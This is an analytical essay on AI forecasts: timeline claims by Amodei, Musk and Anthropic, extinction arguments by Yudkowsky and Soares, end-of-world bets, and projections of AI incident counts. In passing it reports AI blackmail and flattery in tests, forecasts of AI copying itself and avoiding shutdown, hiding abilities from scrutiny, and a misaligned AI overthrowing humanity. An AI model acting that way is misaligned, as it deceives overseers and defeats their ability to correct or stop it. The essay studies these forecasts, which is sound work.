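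The share of lines written by AI is also a poor guide to productivity. AI makes it easy to produce code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write, so its share can rise much faster than useful output. Greenblatt guessed that engineers with 90% of their code written by AI would work less than twice as fast. Amodei estimated in February 2026 that coding models sped up Anthropic's work by 15% to 20% overall. Somebody worried about AI systems improving themselves would learn more from the overall speedup than from whether AI's share of code had reached 90%.

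### Musk's successive years

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, told The New York Times in July 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. In March 2024 he wrote on X that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year". At the World Economic Forum in January 2026 he said this might happen by the end of 2026, and no later than 2027.

Musk's first two statements both point to 2025, so he kept the same date for years before moving it later. AI Forecast Ledger grades the 2025 claim as missed. A determined defender could dispute that grade, because "smarter" has no agreed test and AI had by then outscored nearly everyone on many exams. If "smarter" means better at all intellectual work, the 2025 claim was clearly wrong. In 2026 Musk moved the date without supplying a test, so the same dispute can recur when 2027 ends. A fair score for a hit in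 2027 would include the earlier misses, because a forecaster who keeps predicting "next year" will eventually be right.

### What Anthropic said it expected

In March 2025 Anthropic published recommendations for the US government's plan on AI and wrote in a blog post about them that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Anthropic defines powerful AI as systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, can do anything a remote worker does on a computer, and can work alone on tasks for days or weeks. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, calls millions of copies of such a system "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

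Greenblatt compares the versions of this claim in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (November 2025). Anthropic's blog post cites an essay by Amodei, but the essay says only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. The recommendations say that it "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In the same month as the recommendations, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, with 70% or 80% confidence, that it would take two, three or perhaps four years. So one of the company's forecasts could be proved wrong in 2027, but the other not until 2029.

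Greenblatt tried to turn the boldest version into something testable. He read "early 2027" generously as the first half of the year and assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%. He then listed what powerful AI ought to be able to automate:

- all or nearly all AI research and development, at a pace at least comparable to that of human researchers
- nearly all the remote scientific work of any one company or laboratory, in most relevant fields
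- the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

If AI obviously cannot do any of these at the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed. The first is the easiest to judge, at least for people inside AI companies.

July 2027 is late to find out whether a forecast was right, especially if it was. Greenblatt therefore worked backwards to earlier milestones, using the order of events in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a system of roughly this strength appears in September 2027. He judged that real progress in October 2025 had reached the scenario's June 2025, which put it about four months behind. To fit the scenario's remaining 27 months into the 17 months before March 2027, he compressed them to about 60% of their length.

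| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can usually do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | Engineering tasks of about 1.5 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | A day's task |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | A two-week task |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | A task of many months |
| December 2026 | | All or nearly all research engineering |
| February 2027 | | All or nearly all AI research and development |
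| March 2027 | | Powerful AI |

A speed-up of 5 means that AI is worth as much to the company as having its research engineers think, type and talk five times as fast. Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at 6%. He expected AI in December 2026 to be roughly where the March row puts it, with a speed-up of about 1.75.

Anthropic never endorsed this timeline, so it could reasonably reject any of the milestones. The timeline also assumes fairly smooth progress, so a company counting on a sudden breakthrough could miss every milestone and still be on track. But the timeline gives two people who disagree about 2027 something to check in 2026, which Anthropic's statement alone does not.

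### Where the test stands in December 2026

Progress has been between the two forecasts. In spring 2026, Greenblatt estimated in Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* that the speed-up at OpenAI and Anthropic had risen from about 1.4 at the start of the year to 1.6. That was below the timeline's 1.8, but he had expected only 1.75 by December.

The trend he relied on also proved too slow. He had extended METR's measurements to predict that AI would complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, but in May METR reported a model at 3.1 hours. He had expected AI companies to earn around $100 billion a year by May 2027, a level that OpenAI and Anthropic together reached by July 2026. In April he raised his probability that AI research and development will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often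 do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*.

The later milestones are harder to grade. Anthropic's staff have reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which would put the company close to the September milestone, but Greenblatt doubts such figures. He says in a post, listed among the sources in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, that a true fourfold gain would radically shorten his timelines. The December milestone looks unmet, because if AI could do nearly all research engineering, the median OpenAI researcher would presumably give up more than 40% of the team's staff to keep the latest model.

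Amodei's dates have moved later. In February 2026 he called it a 50/50 hunch that the country of geniuses would arrive in one to two years, "maybe more like one to three", and said he would not be surprised to be off by a year or two. In June he wrote that powerful AI was likely if progress continued for "only a year or two longer", meaning mid-2027 to mid-2028, a period that begins about when Greenblatt's test ends. In September Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress had become drastically faster since the summer. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he described AI as surpassing people "in domain after domain".

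He also told Patel that if the country of geniuses existed, "everyone in Washington would know it". By that standard, his prediction will have missed if people are still arguing in July 2027 about whether it has arrived. Anthropic's decision to delay its next model would not excuse a miss, since Lifland estimates that the delay is a setback of two or three days.

The prediction remains open and will probably fail. Failure would only modestly favour Greenblatt's forecast over Anthropic's, because he put the probability of failure at 94% and Anthropic, on his reading, put it at 50%, a ratio of less than two to one. If powerful AI does arrive in time, the ratio will be more than eight to one in Anthropic's favour.

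### Seventy years of predictions

Critics of short timelines often say that human-level AI has been 20 years away since the 1950s. The best-known evidence is a 2012 study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. They collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that over a third put it 15 to 25 years away. Experts' predictions closely resembled those of non-experts and earlier predictions that had already failed.

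The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that explosive growth in machine intelligence would come in 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years, so his predicted wait had grown from 16 years to 24. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, 40 years after his prediction.

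Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many such predictions to their original sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that their record was better than its reputation. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years, but in the same passage he explained which jobs people would keep. A 1970 magazine article quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research, as promising human-level intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article got Alan Turing's first name wrong. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, only 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, and 42% thought they would take more than 50.

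Muehlhauser dates the peak of this optimism to between 1956 and 1973. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about specialised commercial software, and researchers found only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992.

The collection behind the 20-year finding also has sampling problems. Muehlhauser examined a later version with 65 forecasts and found that 46 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit set of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Its compilers had ties to those futurists, and researchers with other contacts might have found different forecasts. Most early AI scientists published no date, perhaps because the sceptics among them had less reason to.

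A forecaster can keep pushing back a predicted date without reasoning badly. Someone who believes that human-level AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year will consistently give a median estimate of 20 years away, whether asked in 1960, 1980 or 2000. But 60 years without success should make them less confident in that belief, because it implied only a one-in-eight chance of such a long wait.

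The history is a good reason to distrust confident dates, especially from people who have just seen a new method work. It is weaker evidence about today's forecasts, many of which look only one to three years ahead. Forecasters have also begun to move their dates earlier as well as later. The AI Futures Project, for example, brought its forecasts forward in 2026.

### What leaders gain and what they can see

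One reason to discount chief executives' forecasts is that they profit when investors, customers and recruits believe their technology is about to transform the world. But they also see models months before the public does and know how much computing power they have ordered, which is a reason to take their forecasts seriously.

Amodei was in an excellent position to know how much of Anthropic's code AI had written, yet he called the 90% claim "absolutely true" when AI had probably written about half of the code merged across the company. His access did not prevent him from exaggerating about the present, which should be easier to describe than the future. Greenblatt recommends relying on precise figures in official documents, where more people check the wording, and giving little weight to remarks in interviews.

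A forecaster with a motive to exaggerate can still be right. Todd found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic about recent progress, while most outsiders had expected too little. In 2023 Amodei told Patel that within about three years an hour's conversation with an AI would be hard to distinguish from one with a well-educated person, and Patel agrees that this prediction came true. Patel had also assumed that such a system would automate much of white-collar work, but that had not happened.

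Anthropic's caution in buying computing power doesn't show how firmly Amodei holds his date. Patel asked him why the company was not buying far more if it expected a country of geniuses so soon. Amodei answered that he was confident about the technology but unsure how quickly revenue would follow, and that a company that bought for tenfold growth and got fivefold would go bankrupt. This answer is reasonable, and it would justify caution even if he held the date firmly.

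### Sceptics and their deadlines

Predictions that AI will stall should be judged the same way, but many of them set no deadline. In March 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus published an essay titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". ChatGPT appeared eight months later, and much stronger models followed. Marcus could answer that the faults he described, such as unreliable statements of fact, persisted in the new systems. The essay gave no date or score for deciding whether progress had stalled. He has since accepted a proper test, a bet on ten named tasks that will be settled at the end of 2027.

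After ChatGPT scored a D on one of his exams, the economist Bryan Caplan bet in January 2023 that no AI would get an A on five out of six of them by January 2029. GPT-4 earned its first A that March. Unlike Amodei's claim about code, Caplan's forecast was a bet against AI progress, and it covered a much longer period, but its terms left little room for dispute.

Some older sceptical claims were worded too broadly. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that AI researchers were far too optimistic, and Muehlhauser considers his criticisms of the methods of the time largely correct. But Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with those methods. Taken literally, such claims proved false once other methods were developed, just as Amodei's claim is false if "the code" means everyone's code.

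These examples are all famous, so they are a poor sample. AI Forecast Ledger picks the "loudest" predictions and finds that only one in five of the settled ones came true. The State of AI Report, a yearly survey of the field, has a more representative record because its editors make about ten predictions each year and grade every one. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. Most of the misses got the timing wrong, but the editors say their worst recent miss was a sceptical forecast that investment in humanoid robots would trail off because the robots had not found a market.

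## Predicting extinction without giving a date

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that AI will kill everyone if anyone builds superintelligence, but they decline to say when. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns about advanced AI, and Soares is its president. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that current training methods give an AI preferences that nobody chose and nobody can predict, and that a superintelligence would kill people as a side effect of pursuing such preferences. They want governments to make sure that nobody builds one.

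### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares divide claims about the future into "easy calls" and "hard calls". Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes two easy calls from their book. A person who buys one lottery ticket will almost certainly lose, though nobody can predict which numbers will be drawn. An ice cube in a glass of hot water will melt, even though nobody can calculate where each molecule will go. The book's website adds a chess example in *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* An amateur playing against the program Stockfish can predict that it will win without knowing what moves it will make.

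The date when superintelligence will arrive is hard to predict. Another page of the website, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, compares it with the date of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939, but he could not have predicted that the first would be ready in six years. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that not knowing the date is no reason to assume it is far away. In 2021 forecasters on Metaculus expected the first "truly general AI" in 2049, and in 2023 they expected it in 2033.

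The distinction is sound, but the easy predictions rest on experience, and nobody has comparable experience of superintelligence. People have seen countless lottery tickets lose and ice cubes melt, and chess programs have beaten the best human players for two decades. Physicists could also test Szilard's idea in a laboratory by measuring whether splitting uranium released enough neutrons to split more.

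The chess example also assumes that Stockfish is trying to win. It supports the claim that a superintelligence would achieve its aims, but not that those aims would be fatal to people. Lawfare's review of the book lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open. The chess example bears only on whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. The other two questions are how hard it is to align an AI with human wishes and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

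### Why no event may serve as an alarm

In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students responded to the smoke 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* attributes the difference to people's fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but it removes that fear because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it.

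Yudkowsky argues that there will be no fire alarm to warn people that AGI is near. There may be many signs, but people will be able to dispute what each one means. Even the inventors of a technology can miss the signs. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he produced one. Yudkowsky expects most AI researchers to feel that AGI is decades away until shortly before it arrives, because they know less than the people on the leading project and judge the difficulty of AGI by the tools they have now.

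An event that convinced nearly everyone that AGI was close would refute this prediction. No event has done so in nine years, and forecasters' dates for AGI still differ by decades.

Yudkowsky's account of how people would behave has proved less accurate. He expected prominent heads of AI research groups to keep dismissing fears of extinction until the end, but Dario Amodei has delayed Anthropic's next model to improve security and alignment. Yudkowsky also suggested that an AI that seemed smart in conversation would already be an AGI. Chatbots began to seem smart in conversation years ago, but most forecasters still expect AGI in the future.

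*Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the book's website, updates the argument. It argues that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop, so any disaster that served as a warning would have to come from a much weaker AI. People might then draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist tricked a chatbot into helping with a biological weapon, AI companies could argue that a smarter chatbot would have seen through the trick. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the COVID pandemic didn't lead to a ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though experts could not rule out a laboratory leak. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, which examines possible pandemics, military accidents and cyberattacks, also finds it plausible that no warning will produce an adequate response.

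This is a good argument for preparing before a disaster, but it is not evidence that superintelligence would kill everyone, because people can also fail to agree about a danger that doesn't exist.

### What would count against the forecast

Yudkowsky and Soares would clearly be wrong if someone built a superintelligence with methods like today's and people went on living. Their forecast is therefore falsifiable in principle, but three problems make it hard to test.

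Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence has no deadline. If nobody has built it by 2040, human survival until then won't count against the forecast, because they expect people to survive as long as superintelligence doesn't exist. A prediction-market question, *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying*, suggests a more measurable test. It applies if AI systems earn a larger share of world income than human workers do and some people are still alive 24 months later. Traders gave a 46% chance that Yudkowsky would then admit he was wrong. But he could refuse without contradicting himself, by arguing that AI can run an economy without being superintelligent.

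If an extinction forecast comes true, nobody will be left to score it. This is true whether or not the forecast gives a date, so only people who predicted survival can ever see their forecast confirmed.

Intermediate predictions could make up for both problems, but the two sides have agreed on very few. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this shortage their main complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They write for Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the debate. They argue that a theory that makes testable predictions about superintelligence but none about earlier systems is "functionally unfalsifiable".

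Yudkowsky and Soares cite six kinds of behaviour in existing AIs as signs of "alien drives", including blackmail in tests and flattery that fed users' delusions. Barnett and colleagues reply that humans blackmail and flatter too. S.K. answers in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* that chatbots also do things that are hard to explain in human terms, such as one model's obsession with spirals. These examples would be a better test if each side had written down in advance which behaviours its theory ruled out.

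Because Yudkowsky and Soares cite blackmail by AIs as evidence for their theory, they must also accept that a lack of such behaviour makes the theory less likely, at least slightly. They can reasonably call good behaviour weak evidence, because companies train chatbots to sound friendly whatever the chatbots' underlying goals, and an AI that can't yet defeat humanity has little reason to try.

Yudkowsky, in *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology*, uses a fraudulent investment scheme to show why a good record can be weak evidence. The scheme's spokesman tells people to ignore theory and look at the fact that every investor has received 144% of their money back after two years. A fraud would make the same payments before it collapsed. The comparison is fair, but an auditor can expose such a fraud by examining the accounts. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody can yet examine the inside of an AI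 in the same way.

Defenders also argue that the end of a process can be easier to predict than the steps towards it, as in the game against Stockfish. That is often true, but a good theory of the end usually predicts some of the steps. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can also predict where it will appear in the sky before impact. In the 2017 essay, Yudkowsky describes asking a panel of AI experts to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. Only two answered, and he took the silence as a sign that the experts had no model behind their confident talk of distant AGI. One could fairly ask him which improvements in AI safety his own theory rules out over the next two years.

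Yudkowsky has made some testable predictions. Longterm Wiki lists a 2021 bet in which he gave AI more than a 16% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. AI did so in July 2025, which favours him over the tournament's superforecasters, who gave it 2.3%, by about seven to one. That result bears on the speed of AI progress, not on whether a superintelligence would kill people. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, notes that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010". This is a reason to doubt his judgement about dates, but Shariatmadari also says that a person can raise many false alarms and still be right.

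The two sides come closest to a testable disagreement over what happens just before superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a gap between AIs too weak to kill everyone and AIs strong enough to succeed, so a safety method must work the first time anyone uses it on the stronger AIs. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AIs, like large companies today, can resist control in some situations but can't take over the world, so developers could find and fix faults as they appear. Yudkowsky and Soares should become less confident if safety methods keep working throughout such a period, while Barnett and colleagues should become less confident if each method fails as soon as AIs are able to resist it.

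### A bet that pays the pessimist first

An ordinary bet on extinction is useless to the pessimist, who could never collect. *Betting on bad futures* describes the economist Garett Jones's 2012 proposal to pay the pessimist in advance. In early 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. If AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation.

Under the full terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". He also wins if a person deliberately uses an AI to end the world.

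Doubling $100 looks like a bet at even odds, but it is also a 13-year loan. Suppose Yudkowsky gives extinction by 2030 a probability $p$ and could otherwise borrow at an interest rate $r$ above inflation. On financial grounds alone, he should accept if

$$200(1-p) < 100(1+r)^{13}$$

When $r$ is zero, he should accept if $p$ is above 50%. The threshold falls to 35% at an interest rate of 2% and 17% at 4%. At 5.5%, the bet is a fair loan, and he could accept it without believing in any danger. Caplan faces a similar calculation, where $r$ is the rate he could earn elsewhere, and he calls the deal primarily a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%.

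If 2% is the right rate for both men, the bet suggests that Yudkowsky's probability was above 35% and Caplan's was below it. That inference assumes they cared only about the money. Caplan has a perfect betting record, and Yudkowsky had him announce that Yudkowsky was trying to use that record to save the world. With $100 at stake, the joke and the publicity may have been worth more to them than the expected profit.

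If Caplan wins in 2030, the result will provide little evidence about whether the book's forecast is right. Someone who saw a 40% chance of extinction by then would have accepted the bet while expecting to lose. Superintelligence also may not exist by that date.

*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a stronger test of belief, in which Caplan paid Greg Colbourn $250 in exchange for $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date in 2030. Because the loan lasts less than four years, the probability of extinction before repayment must be about 46% for Colbourn to break even at an interest rate of 2%. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us* reports that Colbourn has also made a larger bet, in part to show how serious he is.

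Caplan argues that people who really expected the world to end would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years. That would make sense for someone nearly certain of the date, but someone who expects extinction at an unknown time would probably have to repay the debt before it happened.

### Are extinction probabilities too unreliable for policy?

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to act without waiting for a predicted date. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, object that governments also lack a usable probability. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider the ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic.

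An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Human extinction by AI has no good reference class. We can learn almost nothing from extinct animals or the industrial revolution about whether people will lose control of a superintelligence. Records of present harms don't solve this problem. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal expects that a trend in deaths from AI would imply a very low chance of extinction, but that estimate would apply only to the AI that exists now.

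A good theory can replace a reference class. No asteroid has caused a global catastrophe in modern times, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts, and physics relates an asteroid's energy to the damage it would do. No such theory exists for AI, because the outcome depends on future inventions and what governments do.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, and a good track record may not be enough reason to trust it. Skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI, and forecasting scores are bad at detecting people who overestimate rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows every true probability and another who also knows them but never answers below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion questions for the first to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score.

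That number is so large because they assume the two answer different questions. If both answer the same questions, luck affects their scores almost equally, and roughly 100,000 questions are enough. If every event has a true chance below 1%, about 1,000 are enough. So exaggerated probabilities for rare events can be detected in principle, but nobody has a record that long for events resembling an AI catastrophe.

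Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates of extinction risk are too high, because people who fear AI are more likely to study its dangers or take up forecasting. They would still let governments use forecasts of nearer-term developments, such as AI's effect on jobs. But they think a forecaster's hunch doesn't justify restricting people's freedom, because a government owes those people a justification they can examine.

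The usual reply is that governments can't avoid making an estimate. A government that rejects a safety measure is acting as if the risk were too small to justify the measure, whether or not it writes down a number. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by an employee of Metaculus, adds that writing the number down lets people hold forecasters to account.

A rough estimate of a risk can also be enough to decide whether a measure against it is worth the cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a measure would remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe costing $100 trillion. At a cost of $10 billion, the measure is worth taking if the risk is above 0.1%. At $100 billion the threshold is 1%, and at $1 trillion it is 10%. In the tournament, the median estimate was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Based on those estimates, both groups would accept the measure at $10 billion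 and reject it at $1 trillion, but they would disagree at $100 billion.

The example assumes that somebody knows how much the measure would reduce the risk, and a probability of extinction doesn't contain that information. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised this as a further objection to using such probabilities. Another noticed that the uncertainty also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, since they consider that risk impossible to estimate.

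Narayanan and Kapoor are right that an extinction estimate like 3% can't by itself justify stopping AI development. They prefer policies that help whether the risk is high or low. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) calls this approach resilience and argues that society can limit harm when people deploy AI, even if its abilities grow quickly. That is sensible advice for many dangers. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a superintelligence would leave no time to adapt, so choosing resilience alone means judging that they are probably wrong.

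### Nearer questions that divide the two sides

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for nearer-term questions whose answers would change people's minds. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes the worried participants as experts in the field and the sceptics as mainly superforecasters.

One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that a leading AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer to one of the top questions would close about 5% of the gap between the two groups' estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 (20% and 0.12%), or about one percentage point. The discussions hardly changed anyone's mind. In *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, Rosenberg (2025) also treats this as a sign of the method's limits.

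The 5% depends on how one measures the gap. In this invented example, the worried group gives a 50% chance that the answer will be yes, and the sceptics give 10%:

| | Before the answer | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried group's risk estimate | 20% | 22% | 18% |
| Sceptics' risk estimate | 0.12% | 0.66% | 0.06% |
| Gap in percentage points | 19.9 | 21.3 | 17.9 |
| Ratio of the two estimates | 167 | 33 | 300 |

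If the true chance of a yes is 30%, midway between the two groups' forecasts, the average gap after the answer is 19 points, about 5% smaller than before. A yes would raise the sceptics' estimate more than fivefold, but it would also widen the gap in percentage points because the worried group's estimate would rise too. A no would narrow the gap in points but increase the ratio between the two estimates. The Institute's figure therefore doesn't mean that the sceptics would ignore alarming evidence.

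Much of the disagreement was about timing. The Institute also asked for the probability of a broader set of AI-caused outcomes over the next thousand years: extinction, a major fall in population, or very low well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) calls this one of the study's thought-provoking conclusions. A sceptic can accept that AI may eventually do terrible harm and still reject the urgent measures that Yudkowsky and Soares want. A forecast without a date therefore leaves out much of what the two sides disagree about.

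## Forecasts of future AI incidents

People can check forecasts of ordinary AI failures against an incident database, unlike a forecast of extinction, which nobody would survive to confirm. According to Sidhu and colleagues, predicting how often incidents will happen is established practice in other safety-critical fields, while research on AI incidents has mostly focused on causes and patterns.

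### A projection to 2030

In 2025, a team that had formed around a forecasting hackathon fitted statistical models to the AI Incident Database. The team projected that the database would record 6 to 11 times as many incidents a year by 2030.

The team modelled the yearly total with Poisson regression, a standard method for counts. In simplified form, the expected number of incidents $\mu_t$ in year $t$ is given by

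$$\ln \mu_t = a + bt + c\,\max(0,\ t - 2021)$$

The last term is zero until 2021. After 2021 it lets the growth rate change, because recorded incidents began to rise faster at about that time. The expected count then grows at a constant rate, about 44% a year in the published forecasts. The team gave recent years more weight. Because 2025 wasn't over, it scaled up that year's count using the share of a year's total that had usually appeared by the same month. A second model divided each total among seven types of risk.

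| Year | Median forecast |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 302 |
| 2026 | 438 |
| 2027 | 628 |
| 2028 | 907 |
| 2029 | 1,318 |
| 2030 | 1,902 (90% interval about 1,250 to 2,500) |

Deliberate misuse is the largest category in 2030, with 691 incidents.

The "6 to 11 times" figure is misleading because the team divided the 2030 range by 215, its count for 2024, but described 215 as the 2025 count. Compared with the team's own forecast of 302 for 2025, the projected rise is about four- to eightfold.

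The team tested the model by hiding the later data and predicting the number of incidents in 2022, 2023 and 2024 in turn. The model predicted 91, 120 and 204 incidents, and the recorded counts were 98, 149 and 215. Its average error was 15.7 incidents, compared with 26.4 for a simple rule that scaled up the average of the previous three years. But the simple rule was closer in both 2022 and 2023, so the model's lower average error is due to 2024 alone.

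The uncertainty range is the weakest part of the forecast. After a narrower setting missed the 2023 count, the team widened its 90% intervals until they contained all three test outcomes. Their fit to those three years is therefore no evidence that they will contain 90% of future counts. The 2030 interval also implies average growth of between 33% and 53% a year from 2025. If growth slowed to 25%, the 2030 count would be about 920, far below the interval. The team acknowledges that its model assumes incident counts will keep rising, although they would probably level off once AI use stopped spreading.

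### The first year's result

The Stanford AI Index reported 362 incidents for 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. That is 20% more than the forecast, but the two sources count incidents slightly differently. For 2024, the Index has 233 incidents and the project has 215, perhaps because the project dropped incidents that lacked a risk label. Growth rates are easier to compare. The project expected a 40% rise from 2024 to 2025, and the Index's count rose 55%.

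A much simpler forecast, which assumes the previous year's growth rate repeats, would have done better. The Index's count rose by 56% between 2023 and 2024, and the same rise again gives 364 for 2025, two more than the reported number. The same method applied to the project's own data gives 310, close to the model's 302. One year is not enough to show which method is better, but the model's added complexity made little difference to the first forecast.

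### Past years keep growing

The Index's 2025 total of 362 was soon out of date. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026), which republishes the Index's series, warns that the database's figures for past years may change. Of the 148 entries in Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026, 41 have incident dates in 2025. If the Index counts by incident date and the editors removed nothing, these 41 entries alone raise the 2025 total to 403.

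A forecasting question about a yearly incident count has to specify the date on which the count will be checked, because the count can change after the year ends. For example, the answer to whether the AI Incident Database would list more than 400 incidents for 2025 would have been no in April 2026 and yes by August. The database's own guidance, *Apps and Summaries*, tells users not to treat the database as "a static data product".

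Comparisons between years need the same care, because an older year has had longer to collect late entries. The Index's 2026 edition gives 233 incidents for 2024, the same number as the previous edition, even though Atherton's list for November 2025 to January 2026 includes seven new cases dated 2024. The Index seems not to have updated the older figure, which makes its growth rate fairer because it counted each year's incidents within a few months of that year's end.

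The model's next test is its forecast of 438 incidents for 2026. The three roundups up to July list 166 incidents dated 2026. If editors keep adding 2026 cases at the rate of the last roundup, 91 in three months, the total will reach about 420 by mid-April 2027. That would be close to the forecast, but this projection is based only on how fast editors add cases and doesn't measure how much harm AI is doing.

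### Why a forecast of entries is not a forecast of harm

The database's editors would have to add more than five incidents a day to reach 1,902 in 2030. They added 365 in the nine months to July 2026, or 1.3 a day, and the project's team notes that one person compiled half of the database's reports. The count could fall if that person left, or jump if software took over, whatever happened to the level of harm. The OECD's automated monitor recorded 435 incidents in one month at the start of 2026, more than the Index counted in the AI Incident Database for all of 2025.

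The team says clearly that it is forecasting recorded incidents, but it also recommends that governments concentrate on the fastest-growing types. That recommendation makes sense only if growth in recorded incidents reflects growth in harm. One reason to doubt this is that the team itself expects new EU rules to increase recorded incidents at first, through better detection, and to reduce severe failures later. The predicted rise could therefore occur because the rules were working.

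Abraham and colleagues compared self-driving car incidents in the AI Incident Database with the collision reports that California requires from companies. They used statistical methods to sort the months in each source into phases of risk, such as rare or rapidly expanding. The two sets of results agreed barely more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.062. The database had only 75 self-driving car incidents over 128 months, and more than half of the months had none. Experts who read the same data could find turning points that the statistical methods missed, so Abraham and colleagues propose that expert panels judge which phase a harm has reached, using the statistical methods as an aid.

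Such a judgement could also support a forecast. A hypothetical forecast might give a currently rare type of incident a 65% chance of staying rare and a 30% chance of expanding rapidly. This is less precise than a single-number forecast such as "1,902 in 2030", but closer to what a regulator needs to know.

People can easily confuse database entries with harm. After one of Atherton's roundups called deepfake fraud "a default business model", a Guardian headline said this fraud was happening "on an industrial scale, study finds". Abraham and colleagues point out that the "study" was an informal blog post.

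### The first "real" AI safety incident

In December 2024, the venture capitalist and Forbes columnist Rob Toews predicted that the first real AI safety incident would occur in 2025. He meant an AI system acting outside human control, for example by secretly copying itself to another server or hiding its abilities to avoid scrutiny. He thought the incident would probably not harm anyone.

Manifold's market *10. The first real AI safety incident will occur* let people bet play money on that prediction. It would resolve according to Toews's own review of the year, even if everyone else disagreed. At one point the price implied a 40% chance. A trader commented that they would "gladly bet this down to 20%" if the criteria were stricter and Toews were not the judge. The 40% was therefore partly a forecast of Toews's opinion, and nobody can tell how much of it reflected the chance of an AI incident.

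In *Grading Our 2025 AI Predictions*, Toews (2025) marked the prediction "Wrong", which means "no" under the market's rule. He considered a case in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude to hack several organisations, but the hackers set the goals and Claude did what they wanted. He shows no sign of having favoured himself, since he marked five of his ten predictions wrong.

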